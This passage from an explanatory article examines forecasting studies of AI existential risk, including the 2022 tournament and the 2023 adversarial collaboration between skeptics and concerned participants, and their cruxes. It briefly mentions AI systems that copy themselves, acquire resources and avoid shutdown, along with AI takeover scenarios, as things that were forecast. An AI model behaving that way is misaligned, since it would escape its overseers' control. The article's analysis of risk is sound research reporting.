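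The survey included a small experiment in which Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of three warnings about advanced technology or a news article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly toward concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. This suggests that hearing an unfamiliar argument once is not enough to change someone's mind, but it is a weak test of whether years of study would. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed responded, and those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to do so.

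### Who becomes an expert

People who find the arguments for AI risk convincing are probably more likely to make a career of studying it. If so, AI risk experts would be more worried than other informed people even if the arguments were poor. The high share of experts who had attended effective altruism meetups is consistent with this, as are the lower estimates the institute later obtained from a larger, broader panel.

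But selection affected both groups. Karger recalled three superforecasters who declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks and preferred to spend their time on things like crosswords. The superforecasters who did join may therefore have been more worried than the rest. Karger also thought that some of the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend about 50 hours forecasting them. Both effects would have made the gap smaller than the one between all superforecasters and all experts.

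Karger was less concerned about selection among experts because their estimates resembled those in earlier surveys. That similarity is only partly reassuring, since the earlier surveys may have had the same problem. One reader noted that a 2022 survey of AI researchers had a 17% response rate, and suspected that the median would have been lower if everyone had answered.

Selection could also help explain why so few experts changed their minds. Someone who chose a career because of an argument has usually heard the main objections already, and is unlikely to abandon the argument after reading them again in a comment thread. Such selection is not evidence about whether the argument is right, since a person can enter a field because the danger is real. The tournament has no record of what experts believed before they began studying AI.

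### The best reciprocal scorers

Participants also predicted how superforecasters and experts would answer, and the most accurate predictors gave lower risk estimates themselves. The table uses Hadshar's figures for 2100 to compare the median estimates of the top fifth of predictors with those of everyone in the same group.

| | All superforecasters (88) | Top superforecasters (16) | All AI experts (29 to 30) | Top AI experts (5) |
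|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

The top scorers in the two groups also disagreed much less than the full groups did. The top experts' median extinction risk was 2.7 times the top superforecasters', compared with nearly eight times for the full groups. The top experts also gave a lower extinction risk than superforecasters as a whole.

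Hadshar and the institute say that these lower forecasts deserve more weight if good reciprocal scores indicate accuracy. Some evidence supports that link for short-range questions, but none does for questions about 2100. There were also only five top experts, so their median is one person's answer.

Superforecasters may also have scored higher because they know one another's views. They and the experts were about equally good at predicting what experts would say, and superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so they could predict each other's answers better without knowing more about AI.

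The pattern may also arise because people often assume that others share their views. Someone who gave AI a 20% chance of causing extinction would then predict too high a figure for both groups, so high estimates would go with poor scores even if the estimates were correct. Karger and colleagues did find that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it.

### The search for confirming evidence

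Karger and colleagues offer a psychological explanation in their 2025 journal article. They say the lack of movement would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesian, meaning that they revised their probabilities in proportion to the strength of new evidence. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when they face little risk of soon being proved embarrassingly wrong.

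Under Bayes' rule, a superforecaster would need evidence about eight times as likely if AI causes extinction by 2100 as if it doesn't to move from 0.38% to 3%. An expert would need equally strong evidence in the other direction to move down to 0.38%. Few comments in a discussion thread are that informative, and an argument a forecaster has already considered should not change the forecast at all. Perfectly rational people who had already heard each other's main points could therefore have ended the tournament almost where they began, though they would still have to explain why they gave the other group's judgment so little weight.

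Karger and colleagues cite two findings to support their explanation. Strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts only for the distant future, as one would expect if the prospect of feedback restrained them. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

Both findings have other possible explanations. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only after it surpasses humans should give low risks for 2030 and high ones for 2100, with or without feedback. Someone who finds an argument compelling may expect it to persuade others even after looking for evidence against it. The two findings concern only the people most worried about AI. Superforecasters were just as unlikely to be embarrassed by their forecasts for 2100, and they may have relied too readily on their own favorite theory, that predictions of radical change usually fail.

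In the tournament, the questions that would take longest to resolve also depended most on theory, so the results can't separate the effect of delayed feedback from the effect of the subject's difficulty. A more direct test would ask people the same question but randomly vary how soon they expected to learn whether they were right.

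## The 2023 follow-up and how the tournament shaped it

### Why the institute ran a second study

In the follow-up, Rosenberg and colleagues wanted to find out what drove the disagreement over AI and which questions with answers by 2030 would most change people's estimates of the long-run risk. The tournament had offered few clues, because the two groups often agreed about AI's near future.

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that policy debates about existential risk depend on forecasts that people rarely state. The team had wanted to make public the starting beliefs of experts and accurate forecasters, while accepting that both groups might be wrong. The tournament recorded those beliefs but could not show why they differed so much.

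The study ran from April 1 to May 31, 2023. Forecasting in the tournament had closed five months earlier, so the team knew the results, but it did not publish them until July. Rosenberg and colleagues say that they "partly designed" the study to assess criticisms of the tournament, but two of the three critics they cite, Scott Alexander and Peter McCluskey, wrote in July, after the study had ended. The third, Damien Laird, who described falling engagement within the teams, published a month before the study began. The organizers may well have noticed the same problems themselves, but the July reactions can only have influenced how they analyzed and presented the study. They published it in March 2024 with a forum summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*.

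### Choosing questions that change minds

The idea of looking for informative short-run questions predated the tournament. In a March 2022 proposal, Karger and colleagues suggested collecting early warning signs of each long-run risk. The signs in a good set would correlate strongly with the risk but weakly with one another, so that each added new information. They acknowledged that choosing the signs would depend on experts' hunches, and proposed a way to test the choices before anyone knew the answers.

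Teams would arrange their questions in a conditional tree, in which each answer leads to a different set of forecasts for later events. Other forecasters would then fill in the probabilities, and the organizers would rate each question A by its "Evidence Ratio":

|mean p(X|A) − mean p(X|A′)| ÷ (ε + average spread)

Here p(X|A) is a forecaster's probability for a later event X if A happens, and p(X|A′) is their probability if it doesn't. The spread is the standard deviation of the forecasts within each branch, and ε is a constant. A question scores well if its answer moves the average forecast a lot and leaves the forecasts closer together.

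In one of the proposal's examples, the first question is whether AI will do well on a test of software engineering by 2030. If it does, the chance that the world economy will grow by more than 15% in a year by 2045 is 45%, and otherwise it is 10%. If the forecasts within each branch had a standard deviation of 10 points, the ratio of the gap between the branches to that standard deviation would be about 3.5. A second example starts with whether the Boston Red Sox will win the 2030 World Series. The chance of rapid growth is 15% either way, so the ratio is zero.

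The ratio leaves out how likely A is. Karger and colleagues addressed this in a footnote. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the risk of extinction through nuclear war, but they put its chance at under one in 100,000. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea are far more likely but would barely change the risk. The best questions fall between these extremes. The 2023 study's main measure took this trade-off into account. Participants were also asked to suggest the questions, whereas the organizers had chosen them for the tournament.

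### How the collaboration worked

In an adversarial collaboration, each side first has to describe the other's view fairly, often with a neutral umpire. The two sides then agree on what evidence would count, and researchers usually go on to collect it. In this case, most of the evidence would not be available until 2030, so the participants could only agree on what to look for.

Even collaborations that produce data often leave people's beliefs unchanged. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), Isch, Clark and Tetlock surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% that nobody's had, and 41% that it was complicated. All of them had completed their projects, so the figures exclude collaborations that broke down.

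Many features of the 2023 study addressed complaints about the tournament. Tournament participants had divided roughly 50 hours among AI and several other threats. The 22 people in the new study each spent 25 to 100 hours on AI alone. The institute paid them by the hour for up to ten hours a week, and some continued unpaid.

Laird had doubted that comment threads could handle such complicated arguments. The new study kept an online forum, where moderators started threads on the main disputes and stepped in when people became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a one-to-one video call with someone from the other group. The two summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates. The institute's staff moderated about 35 of these calls.

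The organizers wanted to make sure that skeptics knew the case for AI risk, so they asked them to read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and other material recommended by Open Philanthropy staff. Most skeptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Rosenberg and colleagues describe no comparable program for the worried participants. The study was therefore a better test of whether skeptics would change their minds after hearing the case for concern than of whether worried participants would change theirs after hearing the case against it.

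Participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks the team turned about 11 of the most promising into forecasting questions, and participants spent around ten minutes on each. They made more careful forecasts on four questions, which took about an hour.

### A sharper disagreement

All 11 skeptics came from the tournament, where they had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and impressed the organizers or other participants with their reasoning. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The organizers found the 11 "concerned" participants separately, starting with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. They then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. They wanted people likely to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%.

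This answered McCluskey's complaint that the tournament lacked people who knew the field well. It also left out people with intermediate views. The tournament's median AI expert, who gave a 3% chance of extinction, would have been too worried for the skeptical group and not worried enough for the concerned group. At the start of the study, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median skeptic gave 0.10%. Those figures differ by a factor of 250, while the tournament's expert and superforecaster medians for extinction differed by a factor of about eight. People this far apart may disagree for different reasons than the typical expert and superforecaster did in 2022.

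The outcome being forecast also changed. In the tournament, extinction meant a world population below 5,000. In the new study, an existential catastrophe meant either that nobody survived or that civilization collapsed, with a world economy under $1 trillion a year or a population under one million, for at least a million years. If 4,000 people survived and their descendants rebuilt civilization, that would count as extinction in the tournament but not as an existential catastrophe in the study. If 500,000 people survived and their numbers never recovered, that would count only in the study. Neither definition includes a world in which AI takes control but leaves billions of people alive.

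To check how much of the disagreement depended on nearly everyone dying, the organizers also asked about a disaster in which AI killed more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median forecast was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the skeptics. Rosenberg and colleagues call these forecasts closer than those for existential catastrophe. They are closer as a ratio, but the gap in percentage points was wider, at 31 compared with about 25 at the start of the study. Skeptics did think it much harder for AI to end civilization than to kill most people, but that explains little of the disagreement.

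### Whether the groups understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement. The groups might not have engaged properly with each other's arguments, or they might disagree about what will happen by 2030, about what will happen in the longer run, or about something more basic than AI.

More contact between the skeptics and the concerned group produced little agreement. By the end of the study, the skeptics' median estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. The skeptics' average, however, fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. Five skeptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error, so the rise in their median is poor evidence of persuasion.

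Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But OpenAI had released GPT-4 shortly before the study began, and governments and the public were starting to react. Three of the six cited policy responses. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, partly because so many leading figures had signed a public statement about AI risk. Another went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, and the discussions may have encouraged that thinking. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one now thought an AI takeover more likely relative to an existential catastrophe, and one gave no explanation.

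In a closing survey, participants listed the best arguments on each side. The two groups' lists were similar enough for Rosenberg and colleagues to conclude that misunderstanding was probably not the main problem, though they called the evidence moderate. Each group's account of the other's case still had a notable omission. The concerned group's first argument was that survival would require many things to go right, and a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics' version of the concerned case left it out. The published list of skeptical arguments as the concerned group understood them lacks the point that 2100 is too soon for AI to become so dangerous, even though timing turned out to be one of the main points of disagreement. Elsewhere in the survey, at least two concerned participants did mention delays in putting AI to use.

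The skeptics also spent far more time on the project, a median of 80 hours compared with 31 for the concerned participants. Seven skeptics and six concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group, while one skeptic and three concerned participants were dissatisfied. Some people on both sides may have been able to repeat an argument without understanding why anyone found it convincing.

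### What could change minds by 2030

If the groups mainly disagreed about the next few years, learning what happened by 2030 should narrow their disagreement. To test this, participants estimated how likely each proposed crux was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the crux happened. The researchers then calculated each person's forecast for the case where the crux didn't happen, using the rule that the two conditional forecasts, weighted by the probability of each case, must average to the person's current forecast.

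The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The researchers compared each skeptic with each concerned participant, which made 121 pairs. This question was expected to narrow the gap most for 49 of them, and the next best question for only seven. The table gives the forecasts of the median pair, whose pseudonyms are Blake and Yael.

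| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of existential catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

A yes would drive the two further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly would. A no would bring them closer. To weigh the two cases, the researchers combined Blake's and Yael's probabilities of a yes by taking the geometric mean of their odds. The odds are 0.15 ÷ 0.85 = 0.176 and 0.315 ÷ 0.685 = 0.460. Their geometric mean is 0.285, which corresponds to a probability of 22.2%. The expected gap is then

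0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

Rosenberg and colleagues give a slightly lower figure, 21.48, because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale. For two forecasts p and q, their measure is (p − q) multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the odds. For Blake and Yael it falls from 1.135 to an expected 1.074, a reduction they give as 5.35%. Taking that percentage off the original 22.7 points leaves about 21.48. By either calculation, the best question they found would close about a twentieth of the gap.

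Even this small convergence depends on whose probabilities one uses. Yael's expected forecast after learning the answer is 0.315 × 30.5 + 0.685 × 19.4, or 22.9%, the same as Yael's starting forecast. A consistent forecaster can't expect the answer to lower their forecast on average. The gap shrinks in the calculation only because the combined probability of a yes is lower than Yael's own, so the groups will converge if the skeptics are right that AI will be slow to show these abilities.

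By the same logic, a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't coherently see more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate above 1%. The median skeptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if METR found the dangerous abilities, but saw only a 1% chance of that happening.

Each group said it would learn most from a change of mind among people it already trusted. For skeptics, the most informative question was whether the tournament's median superforecaster would put extinction risk from AI at 5% or more in 2030. For the concerned, it was whether at least three of five named AI alignment researchers would halve their own estimates. (Alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.) If they did, the concerned median would fall to 6%. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered that question would not change their estimates in that case. In expectation,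 learning the answer would widen the median pair's disagreement by about 10%, because both people in the pair thought the researchers would probably not change their minds.

Rosenberg and colleagues think people are more likely to be treating a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of surprising new evidence than to be showing group loyalty. Either way, a trusted colleague's change of mind is a poor basis for agreement when the two sides trust different people.

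Several popular topics were useless as cruxes. Whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year until 2030, or whether the government would require testing of AI systems before release, made no difference to the median person in either group. Participants disagreed about the effect of growth above 15% in a single year, which was a step toward catastrophe in the 2022 proposal's example. Ten said that such growth by 2070 would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would do neither. Some of the eight thought AI could produce such growth only if people had learned to control it.

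The search may have missed better questions. Participants considered most candidate questions for only ten minutes each, and the sample was too small to rank many of them reliably. The researchers also asked only about each crux separately, although several alarming events together might move skeptics much further than any one of them.

### The next thousand years

The groups agreed more about the distant future. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But they still disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the skeptics, three of whom said it would never happen.

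In follow-up calls and written explanations, skeptics gave several reasons for the long delay. Some important tasks might still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. AI's physical skill might lag behind its mental ability, which would make it hard for AI to gain control of resources. Society might also decide not to deploy powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without wide deployment, compared with 4% for the concerned.

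The organizers also asked about a broader set of disasters caused by AI: extinction, a fall of at least half in the world's population, and a collapse in well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale. The table gives the median chance that at least one would happen in each period.

| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
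| Any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

(The skeptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than their total because medians of separate answers need not be consistent.)

On these numbers, the groups disagree more about when AI will do terrible harm than about whether it ever will. But they agree less than it appears, because the broader set combines very different disasters, and two people could both answer 30% for the next millennium while imagining different ones. For the period before 2100, the concerned gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction, while skeptics gave 0.02%. Skeptics thought it more likely than the concerned did that people would misuse AI in ways that made life miserable, at 4% compared with 2%.

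### Different starting points

The fourth explanation was that the groups reasoned differently about the future. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, so they required strong evidence for anything as abrupt as extinction by 2100. The concerned started from the fact that the arrival of humans had often led to the extinction of less intelligent animals, such as large mammals on most continents, and expected humanity to be in similar danger once AI was far more capable than people. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps.

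These starting points help explain why each group could accept that the other's argument was coherent and still reject its conclusion. Skeptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned said that many things would have to go right for it to survive. The groups reached opposite estimates because each treated a different outcome as the default.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary questioned whether this was a difference in worldview. One pointed out that the concerned might trust long theoretical arguments only about AI, which could be special pleading. Another thought the difference came from the positions themselves. Nobody has built a machine that could wipe out humanity, so skeptics can appeal to history, while anyone who expects a break with history has to offer a theory. A third accepted this but replied that complicated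 arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the failure of the argument for AI risk to persuade a group of proven forecasters is a strong sign that it is too weak.

The last reply assumes that skill at short-range forecasting carries over to judging such arguments, which the tournament could not establish. The first objection is easier to test. The Forecasting Research Institute proposed studying whether the same people would trust long theoretical arguments in other debates, and whether such trust is associated with accurate forecasting. It also noticed that skeptics met deadlines more often and answered email more readily, and wondered whether personality played a part. This is only a guess, because each group had just 11 people and the groups were recruited in different ways.

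### The journal version

The study appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025 under a new title, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. Its abstract, on the Wharton School's *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock* page, keeps the main findings but says that neither group changed its long-term risk estimates, where the 2024 report described "mild convergence". The newer wording is a fair summary of the effect of debate, since many of the changes had causes outside the discussions, though the concerned group's median did fall by five points.

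The abstract refers to two studies instead of one. It also puts more emphasis on the participants' achievement in committing in advance to cruxes that would sway their views by 2030. It keeps the 30% to 40% estimates for extreme harm from AI, but now describes them as the point the groups reach when the questions extend to 2500 and beyond. Harrison Durland and Otto Kuusela joined the author list, and Rose Hadshar is no longer on it.
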